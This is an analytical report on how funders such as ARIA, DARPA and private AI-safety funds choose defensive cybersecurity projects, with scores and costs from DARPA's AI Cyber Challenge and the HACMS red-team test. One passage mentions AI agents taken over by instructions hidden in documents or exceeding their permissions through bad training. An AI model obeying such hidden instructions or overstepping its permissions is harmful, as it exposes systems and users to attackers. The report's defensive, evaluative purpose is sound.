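AI companies can also decide who may use a capable model. OpenAI does this when it reserves model credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws. A company that chooses users has to estimate how many are attackers and how much damage each could do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 980 defenders and 20 attackers posing as defenders apply for access. Each defender would prevent 1 unit of harm, and each attacker would cause 50. Admitting everyone gives a net benefit of 980 − 1,000 = −20 units. A check on past work that admits 60% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers lets in 588 defenders and 2 attackers, for a net benefit of 588 − 100 = 488 units. The check is well worth having, even though it turns away 392 defenders.

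The result changes if each attacker has a 90% chance of getting a similar model elsewhere, because the company's decision then accounts for only a tenth of the harm they cause. Admitting everyone gives 980 − 100 = 880, while the check gives 588 − 10 = 578. The check helped when the company was well ahead of its rivals, but now it does more harm than good. A company should therefore loosen its access rules as comparable models spread, and it can justify the timing only if it has estimated how far behind the alternatives are.

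Requiring a proven record of finding flaws favors people who are already good at security. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used library may never have reported a flaw, but she is best placed to fix that library, and attackers may be studying it. A company could accept proof that applicants are responsible for a piece of software instead of proof that they have found flaws in other people's software. This is easy to verify for open-source projects, which publicly record who can approve changes.

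### Answers to the three questions

These are the answers for the four programs whose published grounds for choosing are the fullest:

| Program | How do costs change for attackers and defenders? | What if attackers use the result? | Do the answers affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford's def/acc program | Argues in general for better shields | Not addressed | They define the theme but do not rank founders |
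| Foresight Institute's security call | Argues that manual defense cannot keep up with automated attack | Not addressed | They explain the choice of field |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Left to each recommender | Left to each recommender | Possibly, but the published amounts do not show it |
| OpenAI's model credits | States a preference for defenders | Usage rules forbid attacks | Yes, in the choice of users |

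OpenAI considers attackers most directly. It sells the model, so it would take much of the blame for an attack that used it. A charity that pays for someone else's tool would be blamed less. This suggests that funders think about misuse mainly when they expect to be held responsible for it, though four programs are too few to establish that.

### The case for informal selection

Careful review is expensive relative to small grants. Suppose three experts each spend a day on every application at $1,000 a day, and one application in ten succeeds. The funder then spends $30,000 on review for each award, which equals 60% of a $50,000 grant but only 1.5% of a $2m grant. The Foresight Institute, where a $50,000 grant is now typical, therefore has a good reason to decide quickly, because the money would be better spent on more grants. That reason is weak for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which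 has recommended more than $2m for a single organization. The 11 grants that the Frontier Model Forum announced averaged more than $450,000, which is also enough to justify a thorough review.

A maintainer who needs two months of help with a dangerous flaw cannot wait eight months for a panel to decide, and advances in AI can make a good proposal obsolete in that time. Experts who know a field can also recognize a promising person or idea that would score badly on a form.

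The 2025 round offers some evidence about how well quick judgments match slower ones. Speculation grants had already paid about $6.7m to organizations that recommenders later endorsed, and only $0.59m of that exceeded what the recommenders thought those organizations should get. The recommenders therefore supported more than 90% of this funding after the slower process. But this figure leaves out organizations that received a speculation grant and then no recommendation, which are the clearest cases of disagreement.

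A formal process does not guarantee better reasoning about attackers. For one set of grants on AI safety and security, more than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications for the UK AI Security Institute. An expert panel then assessed them on merit and potential impact, criteria as broad as any the private funds use, and the institute chose 20.

### The case against it

The main problem with informal selection is that it leaves nothing to evaluate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much each group of recommenders gave to each organization, which is more than most private funders do. But unless the applicant gives permission, it shares its evaluations only with its own advisers, affiliates and other funders. If a criminal later obtains a funded tool, outsiders cannot find out whether the recommenders foresaw this and accepted it or never considered it. The recommenders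 may not remember either, and so may repeat the mistake.

Conflicts of interest are also harder to rule out. Andrew Critch established the fund with Tallinn's support and helped design its method. He is also the volunteer president of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that provided the fund's first $2m and for which the fund's assessors recommended $549,000 in 2026. The fund publishes all these facts, and none of them shows that anyone favored the charity, but an outsider would need the assessors' reasons to be sure. Three of the twelve assessors in 2025 were anonymous, which protects them from lobbying but prevents outsiders from checking their connections.

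The funders also support one another. In 2026 the fund recommended about $1.1m for the Foresight Institute, which makes grants itself. If both reject an applicant, the two decisions may reflect the same opinions. In a field with few donors, a shared blind spot about misuse could affect most of the available funding.

A short record would meet most of these objections. For each award, the person who made the choice could write a paragraph naming the attacker, the expected users and the strongest rejected project, and the fund could keep it private for three years. This would take ten minutes, which is reasonable even for a $30,000 grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to do less than other funds, because its recommenders already enter numerical estimates and its application form already asks applicants what information the fund may share.

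## Award lists: what the programs chose

When a funder keeps its reasons private, outsiders can still look at what it funded. ARIA and DARPA both publish their winners, and comparing them with the criteria gives some idea of whether the criteria guided the choice. Outsiders can also use the lists to estimate how many funded projects involve an attacker.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA awarded its money in separate rounds, one for each part of the program:

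| Part of the program | What ARIA funded | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | No sums on the project list |
| Social science | 6 teams | £3.4m offered |
| Applications, first phase | 9 teams | £5.4m offered |
| Machine learning | Up to 5 teams, to prepare full proposals | £18m main award cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | 8 projects | £22m |

ARIA also offered £14.2m to teams building its software tools.

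The call described a set of mathematicians who could build on one another's results, and the theory group is close to that. ARIA's list includes three projects led from Oxford, three from Pisa and Tallinn, and two by independent researchers. Six of the 22 titles refer to categories, which mathematicians use to study how structures fit together, and five refer to probability. By August 2026, ARIA had marked seven projects as closed and 15 as active.

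Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads one of the active projects, on "supermartingale certificates". A supermartingale is a quantity that, on average, never rises over time. If engineers can define one for a water system so that it is never negative, starts at 1, and is at least 100 whenever a tank overflows, the chance that a tank ever overflows is at most 1 in 100. David Dalrymple wanted this kind of upper limit on harm when he designed the program.

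The same example shows what a project can miss if it does not consider attackers. If each of two pumps fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the other, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. But someone who has broken into the control system can switch off both at any time. A limit calculated from chance failures does not cover that attack unless the engineers' model includes an opponent who can choose the worst moment. The theory could include such an opponent, but none of the 22 titles mentions one.

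The application projects had less to do with security than the theory did. ARIA gave energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples of suitable areas, and the first phase paid teams to work out requirements, gather datasets and set benchmarks. Nine teams won funding, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford projects is about AI that runs business processes.

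HASH, a start-up, leads a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how drugs move through it, and hopes to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. The technology company Mind Foundry is working with WSP, an engineering consultancy, on AI for maintaining bridges, roads and buildings. Mind Foundry puts the average age of these structures at more than 50 years and expects better maintenance to save billions of pounds.

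Both projects fit ARIA's 2024 criteria well. Operators could not yet rely on AI for the work, and success would be worth a lot of money. The danger in each project is error, delay or decay. Criminals and hostile states attack supply chains, so a model of drug deliveries could have included such attacks, but ARIA had not asked for that.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase for these teams. The existing projects continue to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. It explained that rapid progress in AI had disproved its earlier hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The application projects were meant to show that people could use AI through a much safer channel than a general-purpose chatbot. A safer channel does less good if a criminal can use a different AI system, whereas software without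 exploitable flaws protects its users whichever system the criminal has. ARIA did not make this argument explicitly, but it is the most natural explanation for its move toward cybersecurity. That move is also the clearest case of ARIA considering attackers when it chose between groups of projects.

### The cybersecurity awards

Applications for the first cybersecurity round closed on 1 July 2026, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants. By mid-October ARIA had reported eight funded projects on its program page. A month later it was still promising on its funding page to announce the winners "in the coming months". By late November it had added the total, £22m, to the program page but had not named the teams. ARIA mentions only two of the targets there, software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

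Both targets match the 2026 criteria. Android code reaches an enormous number of people, and a component that confines AI agents protects what they might damage. The call left open whether to favor reach or ease of adoption, and the two targets resemble the two sides of that choice. ARIA appears to have backed both, which is sensible when nobody can forecast how many organizations will run agents.

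The round totalled £22m, more than the £20m that ARIA had advertised for up to six blue teams and a red team. At the prices in the call, that could cover either eight blue teams, which would cost at least £20m, or seven blue teams and a red team, which would cost at least £19.5m. In both cases, the red team has to spread its one attack week per cycle over more components than ARIA planned for. If ARIA did not hire more attackers, each component will be tested less thoroughly, and a clean result will be weaker evidence that the component is secure.

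The list will also grow, because ARIA now accepts blue-team proposals on a rolling basis. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off.

### Entrants and finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge

Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants in DARPA's contest, while DARPA reported receiving nearly 40 systems. The counts may differ because a few teams entered without submitting anything that could run. Seven of the 42 entrants, or one in six, advanced, and each won $2m.

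When DARPA announced the semifinal results, it named the finalists but not the small businesses it had paid to take part. Trail of Bits was both a finalist and one of the paid businesses. The names of the others would help an evaluator judge DARPA's advance awards. If DARPA paid seven businesses and they were no better than the other entrants, about one of them should have reached the final, since about one in six entrants did. Three or four would suggest that DARPA had picked strong companies or that its money had made them stronger.

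Three of the finalists came from universities, three from industry, and one from both:

| Team | System | Background | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Academic | Relies on conventional testing tools and uses AI mainly to suggest starting inputs |
| Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | Academic | Runs 23 separate AI strategies, each in a simple script |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Industry | Uses several AI models together and learns from failed patches |
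| Shellphish | Artiphishell | Academic | Combines 53 components covering nearly every known technique |
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Mixed | Runs several independent flaw finders and eight patching agents |
| Theori | RoboDuck | Industry | Has AI agents list suspected flaws, then prove and patch them |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | Industry | Splits the work into fixed steps and uses mid-priced AI models only where older tools fall short |

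DARPA chose these teams purely by score, yet the group is varied. This variety helps defenders, who can run several systems on the same program and catch flaws that one alone would miss.

The designs also differ in how useful they would be to an attacker. All seven teams used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one crashes it. Five teams also built AI agents that deliberately write crashing inputs. Lacrosse used AI to identify suspected flaws but sent them straight to its patching system, without first having AI write an input to prove each one. That part of the system would help a criminal less, because a patch for a flaw that may not exist is little help in a break-in. Lacrosse's fuzzers still produce crashes that an attacker could use, and DARPA's formula included no credit for designs that offer attackers less.

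AI wrote over 90% of Fuzzing Brain's code from the team's instructions. This suggests that a capable criminal group could build its own flaw finder without much labor, in which case the finalists' open-source releases helped attackers less than they seem to have. It also suggests that defenders could have built one cheaply without the contest. Both inferences are tentative because the team's members were specialists who had a year to improve their system after the semifinal.

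### Coding the projects

A simple way to compare the lists is to ask the same four things about each project. The coding rule is as follows:

1. **What it protects.** This comes from the funder's or team's own description.
2. **Whether an attacker appears.** The answer is yes if the description of the project, or of the group it belongs to, mentions people who attack or defense against them.
3. **Whether the result could help attackers.** The answer is yes if someone could use the published result against a third party without doing substantial research first.
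4. **Whether the reason for the award mentions attackers or misuse.** Only reasons that the funder gave when it announced the winners count. Arguments in the original call do not, because they applied equally to the losers.

The sample has 34 projects: all 22 theory projects, the three application projects described above, the two cybersecurity projects with announced targets, and the seven finalists. It leaves out the other 18 projects in the social science, application and cybersecurity groups, the teams building ARIA's tools, and the teams that only wrote proposals for the cancelled award.

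| Group | Coded | What the projects protect | Attacker appears | Result could help attackers | Reason mentions attackers or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA theory | 22 | People affected by errors in AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARIA applications | 3 | Drug supplies, bridges and buildings, business processes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARIA cybersecurity | 2 | Android devices, and systems that AI agents can reach | 2 | 0 | 0 |
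| AI Cyber Challenge finalists | 7 | Widely used open-source software | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **34** | | **9** | **7** | **0** |

About a quarter of the 40 projects involve an attacker. The total rises to 15 if we include the other six cybersecurity projects, which all answered a call that required applicants to describe an attacker. The remaining 25 protect people from an AI system's mistakes or from ordinary failures. Those projects do what the 2024 version of Safeguarded AI set out to do, but calling the whole £59m program defensive technology stretches the term.

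ARIA has moved much further toward security when measured by money than by number of projects. Its cybersecurity projects cost £2.75m on average, compared with at most £0.6m for its application teams and about £0.57m for its social science teams. Cybersecurity accounts for eight of the 23 projects in these three groups but about 71% of the money, if ARIA spent everything it offered to the other two groups.

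All seven projects whose results could help attackers are security projects. This is hard to avoid, because a team has to find flaws before it can fix them. A funder therefore cannot assume that a defensive project carries no risk of misuse.

The zeros in the last column depend partly on the coding rule. DARPA said that the finalists were the teams with the highest scores. ARIA said that its theory group brought together a wide range of expertise, and that its cybersecurity projects target systems where proofs would bring "outsized, widespread resilience gains". A more lenient coder could accept that last reason, since it concerns defense. ARIA also argued publicly for the whole call in SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, where it asked whether proofs could support a huge effort to harden critical systems against attackers who use AI. If the rule accepted arguments made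 in the call, the two cybersecurity projects would change to yes, and the total would be 2 of 34. The finalists would stay at zero under either rule because DARPA's scoring formula had no term for attackers.

### Borderline cases

The verified component in the project on containing AI agents would limit what an agent can do, whether a criminal has taken it over with instructions hidden in a document or it exceeds its permissions because its developers trained it badly. Only the first case involves an attacker. The table lists the project as having one because ARIA describes the whole group as cyber defense and assumed in its call that an attacker had captured the agent. Under the 2024 plan, ARIA could have funded nearly the same component as protection against the AI itself.

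It is harder to code whether models of physical systems help attackers. A good model of pharmaceutical supply chains could show which warehouse closure would cause the worst shortage, and one of aging bridges could show which is closest to failing. A maintenance planner and a saboteur would both want those answers. The table codes these projects as no help to attackers because a saboteur would still have to plan and carry out the attack, and because teams can publish their methods without the data. If any useful information counted as help, both projects would change to yes and the total would rise from seven to nine. ARIA was paying for datasets in this phase, so it would have been worth asking who may see them.

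Two of the theory projects, one on logic for verified machine learning and one on faster methods for verifying neural networks, may be more relevant to security than their titles suggest. A common goal of this kind of verification is to prove that small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels in an image, cannot change the system's decision. Attackers make such changes on purpose, for example to get a prohibited image past a filter. The table counts both projects as "no" because neither title mentions attackers. If the teams do have this goal, the table undercounts by two.

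A second person applying the same rule would probably agree on nearly all the entries about attackers and reasons, which depend on the words a funder used. They might well disagree about whether a project could help attackers, since that requires judging what a criminal can do. Before relying on these counts, an evaluator should have two people code the projects separately, at least one of them with experience attacking systems, and report how often they agreed.

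### Awards to organizations

The table has no private funds because the four questions suit a project with a single output, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its recommendations by organization. A single amount may cover a dozen projects at one charity, including one that involves attackers and another that could help them.

The problem is worse when the recipient makes grants itself. The fund's recommendation of about $1.1m for the Foresight Institute could support a security tool, a neurotechnology project or a workspace in Berlin. To code that award, an evaluator would have to trace the money to the institute's own grants, each made for the institute's reasons rather than the fund's. Unrestricted support is often better for the recipient, because a small organization can move staff to an urgent problem without asking permission. But it makes it harder to find out whether anyone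 considered misuse at any stage.

A private funder could make its award list easier to assess, without restricting the grants, by asking each recipient a year later which security tools it had released and who was using them. Answering would take an afternoon for an organization with one or two such tools.

### What award lists cannot show

The main limitation is that funders publish the proposals they chose but not the ones they turned down, and an evaluator needs both to know whether a criterion affected the choice. In a hypothetical round, ARIA receives 40 proposals and funds eight, seven of which have targets with more than a million users. If 20 of the 40 proposals had such targets, 35% of them won (7 of 20), against 5% of the others (1 of 20), and reach clearly mattered. If 35 of the 40 had such targets, the success rate was 20% in both groups (7 of 35 and 1 of 5), and reach made no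 difference, even though the list of winners is identical.

Every cybersecurity project in the table involves an attacker because the call required one. Every finalist built a system that finds flaws because the contest was for such systems. These entries therefore show how the funders defined the competition, but not how they ranked the entrants.

Short descriptions cause a different error. A project title has about ten words and may not mention an attacker even if the team has spent months thinking about one. Coding from short descriptions is more likely to miss an attacker than to record one wrongly, so the share of projects with an attacker is probably somewhat too low. The error could be large for the 22 theory projects, which were coded mostly from their titles.

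Award lists also go out of date. ARIA's blue teams choose a new target every eight weeks, so the two targets ARIA has announced may be only their first. By the end of 2027, each team could have worked on several components that appear on no award list.

Funders can choose a good defensive portfolio without a written argument for it. An expert who has spent twenty years repairing servers may pick the right component to verify without ever estimating what that would cost an attacker. The AI Cyber Challenge's formula did not mention variety, but it produced a varied group of finalists. So the zeros in the table are not evidence that the projects are poor. Finding out whether they work requires testing them or seeing who uses them. The zeros do make it harder for other funders to copy a success.

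Funders could remove part of this uncertainty without naming applicants. ARIA, for example, could publish how many proposals it received for each type of target in each round, and how many of those it funded. The UK AI Security Institute already comes close to this by reporting how many of its shortlisted applications it funded. With a breakdown by type of target, an outsider could calculate the success rates in the example above.

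## Controlled tests: competition results and red-team exercises

Controlled tests can show whether the technology a program funded works. In its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA tested competitors' systems on planted software flaws. In an earlier program, HACMS, it hired attackers to try to break into vehicles that ran verified software.

### What the systems found and fixed

For the August 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers planted 59 flaws in five open-source projects. The competing systems together found 22 and patched 15, according to program manager Carney's award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

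The final was a larger and longer test, in which the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI credits. The organizers issued 48 scored challenges in seven phases. These contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so some older accounts give lower success rates.

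| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. The share of flaws found more than doubled, while the share of found flaws that the systems also patched rose by about a sixth. In its announcement, DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but it is a share of all 63.

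The table does not show why the results improved, since the final used newer AI models and different software, the weaker teams had dropped out, and each team could spend roughly ten times as much on AI per challenge. The totals also combine every system's results, while a maintainer would probably run only one system. The best system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, proved 43 flaws and patched 31, counting both real and planted flaws.

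The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches for them. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects, with 12 patched. They do not explain the difference, but the organizers were still reporting flaws to maintainers after the contest, so the later count is probably more complete. Every team found at least one real flaw, which is good evidence that the systems work on more than planted flaws.

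### What a fix cost

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per competition task and noted that companies pay outsiders who report a flaw anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defines a success as a correct proof, patch, bundle or judgment of a warning. He puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for AI models.

These figures imply about 2,360 successes. The submission tables in Zhang and colleagues contain only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, a cost of more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted repeated proofs of the same flaw, since Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw.

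The cost per patch is more useful to a maintainer. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on 31 correct patches, or $3,300 each. Theori spent about $32,000 on 20, or $1,600 each. These sums exclude the years spent building the systems and the time a maintainer would need to review their output. They are still low enough to interest a company that depends on the software, but not a volunteer.

### Why Team Atlanta won

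Team Atlanta won $4m, Trail of Bits $3m and Theori $1.5m. The table combines the published scores with counts of correct submissions, calculated from each team's totals and accuracy rates:

| Team | Final score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Share of patches correct | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79% | $39,600 |
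| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that system stability accounts for most of the gap. Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth phases. The most likely cause is the Wireshark challenge in the third phase, which needed about a terabyte of disk space for its 47 test programs and could crash systems that managed storage badly. Lacrosse's central scheduling computer ran out of memory, and the system never recovered.

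Atlantis, the winner, earned nothing on the challenges for Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, because it stopped working on them without reporting an error. Shellphish had set its AI budget incorrectly.

These diagnoses are partly guesses, because the teams chose which logs to send to the organizers. Several of the study's co-authors also belonged to Team Atlanta, the winner. But the study concludes that the effects of technique and reliability cannot be separated in the scores, whereas a study biased toward the winner would have credited its superior techniques. In its own account of the final, Team Atlanta also says its greatest challenge was balancing innovation with stability.

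Trail of Bits beat Theori to second place because of its higher accuracy. Theori led by about 227 points to 220 before the accuracy multiplier, which reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by 0.6. Theori finished 8.7 points behind and won $1.5m less. Most of Theori's invalid patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because it generated many patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

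The penalty was still mild. Only 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches were correct, and the team lost about 7% of its score.

### Reading the ranking as defensive value

The ranking is a poor guide for a funder deciding which technique to develop further, though it is informative for a hospital that wants to run one of these systems unattended and should therefore care about reliability.

The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, may have been a better investment than its rank suggests. It proved 41 flaws, almost as many as the winner, but a bug in its submission software cost it most of its patch points. Fixing such a bug is probably much easier than inventing a better way to find flaws. If the team had patched half of the flaws it proved, the 17 extra patches would have earned more than 90 points at the winner's average of 5.5 points per patch, and bundle points would have added enough to put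 it in second place.

The same team judged the most static-analysis warnings correctly, 10 of 13. Eight of the 13 described real flaws, so a system that approved every warning would have been right about eight, only two fewer.

The order of the teams by AI spending almost matches their order by score, but funders can't conclude from this that more AI credits improve defense. A system that crashes on the third day also stops spending, so differences in stability would produce this pattern even if extra credits had no effect on defense.

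A funder can avoid most of these problems by asking for results on each flaw. Two systems that each find 28 flaws are more useful together if they find different ones, but total scores don't show whether they do.

### How much AI added

To judge what the competitors contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the same 63 planted flaws. The first was ordinary fuzzing, which needs no AI. They ran it on 16 processor cores for up to six hours per test program and combined the results of three runs. It found 34 flaws (54%), with 30 of 40 in C and 4 of 23 in Java. Java programs often need carefully structured inputs, which random changes rarely produce.

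The seven systems together found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. This is the best estimate of what they added to an existing method, and it is well below the headline figure of 54. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges about a recent change to a program, where the list of changed lines shows roughly where to look. AI also helped when an input had to meet several conditions at once, such as a valid document format with a compressed section inside.

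For patching, the comparison tools were a minimal AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding assistant. Both used a model available to the competitors and received the input that triggered each flaw. The minimal agent correctly patched 31 flaws, and Claude Code patched 33. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a team combining these ordinary techniques with reliable engineering would have finished in the top three.

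Passing the automated checks was weak evidence that a patch was correct. When experts read the patches that had passed, they found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's were wrong. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits had lower error rates, at 16% and 21%. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. One changed how a program unpacks links inside an archive, which could break archives that had worked before.

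The organizers also checked submitted patches by hand after the event, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), an account of Team Atlanta's patching component. The count of 43 patched flaws is therefore more trustworthy than one based on automated tests alone.

### Tests in 2026

Outsiders have had trouble repeating the contest because the teams built their systems for a cloud environment that the organizers have since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to run on ordinary machines and tested it on eight open-source projects. The adapted system found 10 previously unknown flaws, three of them severe. Searching for unknown flaws is a more realistic test than searching for planted ones, but it gives no success rate because nobody knows how many other flaws the projects contain.

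Other researchers have compared the systems with newer tools on the contest's own flaws:

| Test | Flaws | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, patching | All 63, with the crashing input supplied | Best coding agent about 45; weakest about 36; Claude Code in 2025, 33 |
| Sheng and colleagues, finding | The 40 in C | FuzzingBrain V2 36; Atlantis in the final 29; Claude Code 26; original FuzzingBrain 14 |
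| Luo and colleagues, finding | 39 in C, C++ and Java | Code-Augur ahead of Atlantis and Claude Code |

The patching test has the fewest problems. In February 2026, members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, tested 10 combinations of coding agents and AI models (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). They used the agents' default settings and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. About a fifth of the best combination's patches passed every automated check but were still wrong, compared with about two fifths of the weakest combination's.

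The best agent's 45 correct patches are close to the 43 that all seven finalists produced together, but the finalists had the harder task. They usually had to find a flaw before patching it, and to divide their time among dozens of challenges. For example, a simple agent inside Atlantis can patch one Wireshark flaw in isolation, but in the contest Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw and spent most of that time compiling Wireshark. Laboratory results may therefore overstate performance in use. Team Atlanta's patching component repaired 84 of 92 flaws (91%) in the team's own evaluation, according to *PatchIsland*, and 31 of 43 (72%) in the final.

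*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the result most favorable to a finalist's successor. The rebuilt system found 36 of the 40 C flaws for $1,786, or about $50 per flaw found. But its developers told it which test program and error detector to use for each flaw. A maintainer would not know this, and Wireshark alone has 47 test programs. The system also used newer AI models than the 2025 entrants, and its developers had already competed on these flaws. Claude Code found 26 flaws with the same hints and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge, so its result was not fully automatic either.

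In *Code-Augur*, Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) ran Atlantis again to compare it with their own tool, which makes the comparison fairer. Each tool had four hours per challenge. Code-Augur has an AI agent write down the assumption behind each judgment that a piece of code is safe, then uses fuzzing to look for an input that violates it. It found between 34% and 370% more flaws than its rivals, depending on the rival, the AI model and which of two sets of flaws was used. The second set contained 24 real flaws disclosed between February and April 2026, too recent for the AI models to have learned them easily. The main reason for caution is that the researchers were testing their own tool against a system designed for a large cloud.

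These tests suggest that the finalists' lead over general-purpose tools was short-lived. A funder deciding in 2026 whether to support one of the seven systems should therefore compare it with a current coding agent rather than the state of the art in 2023.

### Planted flaws and absent attackers

The contest shows what the systems could do under fixed conditions, with known software, a budget, a time limit and a computer to check the answers. The organizers could measure this because they had planted the flaws and knew how many there were.

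It also means that the 86% does not apply to ordinary software. The organizers' notes show that they intended the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and one other project mainly to test patching, so they made many of them easy to find. A few were artificial backdoors that, unlike real ones, were marked with the word "flag", and an agent could fix them by deletion.

The results on real flaws are a better guide to the offense-defense balance than those on planted flaws, and they are less encouraging. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found but only 12 of the 25 real ones. An attacker running the same systems would have had 25 flaws to try to exploit, while a defender would still have had 13 to fix. The sample is small, and maintainers can write the missing patches themselves after a private report. Still, repair lagged behind discovery on the real flaws, even though the scoring rule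 gave more points for patches.

Nobody in the AI Cyber Challenge attacked the finished patches as a criminal would, by looking for another way to reach the same flaw.

DARPA also did not measure how much the systems would help attackers. It could, for example, have timed professional attackers as they produced working attacks on one set of targets with a released system and on another set without it. If, to use invented numbers, the system cut the attackers' time from ten days to two, and cut the time defenders took to write, review and install a patch from 40 days to 35, it would have helped the attackers more. The contest's figure of 45 minutes per patch covers only the writing, and review and installation usually take much longer.

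### HACMS

DARPA had already used attackers to test systems in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, which began in 2012. Researchers had recently shown that they could take over a car's controls remotely, and DARPA wanted vehicles that nobody could hijack that way. Its teams rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. They used the verified seL4 kernel to divide the helicopter's computer into separate compartments, so that breaking into one would not give an attacker access to the others.

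Kevin Hartnett reported in Quanta Magazine in 2016 that, when the project started, hackers could have taken over the Little Bird helicopter almost as easily as a home Wi-Fi network. In the summer of 2015, a red team spent six weeks trying to take over the rebuilt version, with more access to its computers than a real enemy could expect. The team started with control of one compartment of the computer system, as if it had already broken in, but could not get out of that compartment or disrupt the flight.

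The red-team exercise is stronger evidence about defense than a score in the AI Cyber Challenge, because the attackers were people who could change their plans and the results could be compared with a version of the same vehicle from before the work. Starting the attackers inside one compartment also tested what happens after the first defense fails, which is when separation between compartments matters.

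The comparison does not show that the proofs were responsible for the result, because the teams redesigned the software, rewrote important parts of it and used a verified kernel all at once. Much of the code had no proof, including the ordinary operating system in the compartment where the attackers started. A good unverified kernel that separated the compartments in the same way might also have survived six weeks. DARPA would have needed a third helicopter with the new design and an unverified kernel to separate these effects.

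Six weeks is also short. If a red team has a 20% chance of breaking in during any six-week period, one failure is not surprising. An attacker with the same chance in every such period would have about a 98% chance of succeeding within two years. A valid proof changes this calculation only for the attacks it covers. An enemy could still jam the helicopter's radio or deceive the people who control it.

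The result also provides little evidence about what such software would cost or how widely it could be adopted, because DARPA's teams included some of the few specialists who could do this work and they rebuilt only a handful of vehicles. People wrote the proofs, so the result can't show whether AI will, as ARIA hopes, make such software cheap enough for ordinary use.

The test also did not assess who would benefit from the defense. A military helicopter that nobody can hijack is safer for its operators and more dangerous to the people it is used against. Civilian uses of the same kernel, such as protecting a medical device, raise this problem much less.

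### ARIA's sprints

ARIA plans to repeat this kind of test in each of its eight-week cycles, and the first attacks could not begin before mid-October 2026. Even then, one cycle would provide little evidence about the program, because the early components are meant to be the easiest.

ARIA could make the later results more informative by borrowing DARPA's method and giving the red team a few altered copies of each component, with known mistakes in the parts that the proofs do not cover. One copy might have a rule missing from its specification, and another might rest on a false assumption about the operating system. If the attackers found nine of ten known mistakes and nothing in the genuine component, that would be strong evidence that the genuine component had few mistakes of this kind. If they found only two, their failure to find any in the genuine component would mostly show that a week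 was too short.

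## Records of use after the competitions

DARPA measured the finalists' systems for six days in August 2025, under conditions it controlled. After that, the systems could protect people only if someone ran them on real software, maintainers accepted the fixes and users installed them. Records exist for each step, but many come from people who benefit from a high count.

### Who runs the released systems

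All seven finalists released their code. More than half a year later, Chin and colleagues examined it and called the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Three teams had published versions that run on a single machine, and a fourth had written instructions for running its system on one. The other three still depended on the contest's defunct cloud servers. None of the seven could be separated into reusable parts, so a maintainer who wanted to combine one team's flaw finder with another's patch writer would have had to rebuild one inside the other.

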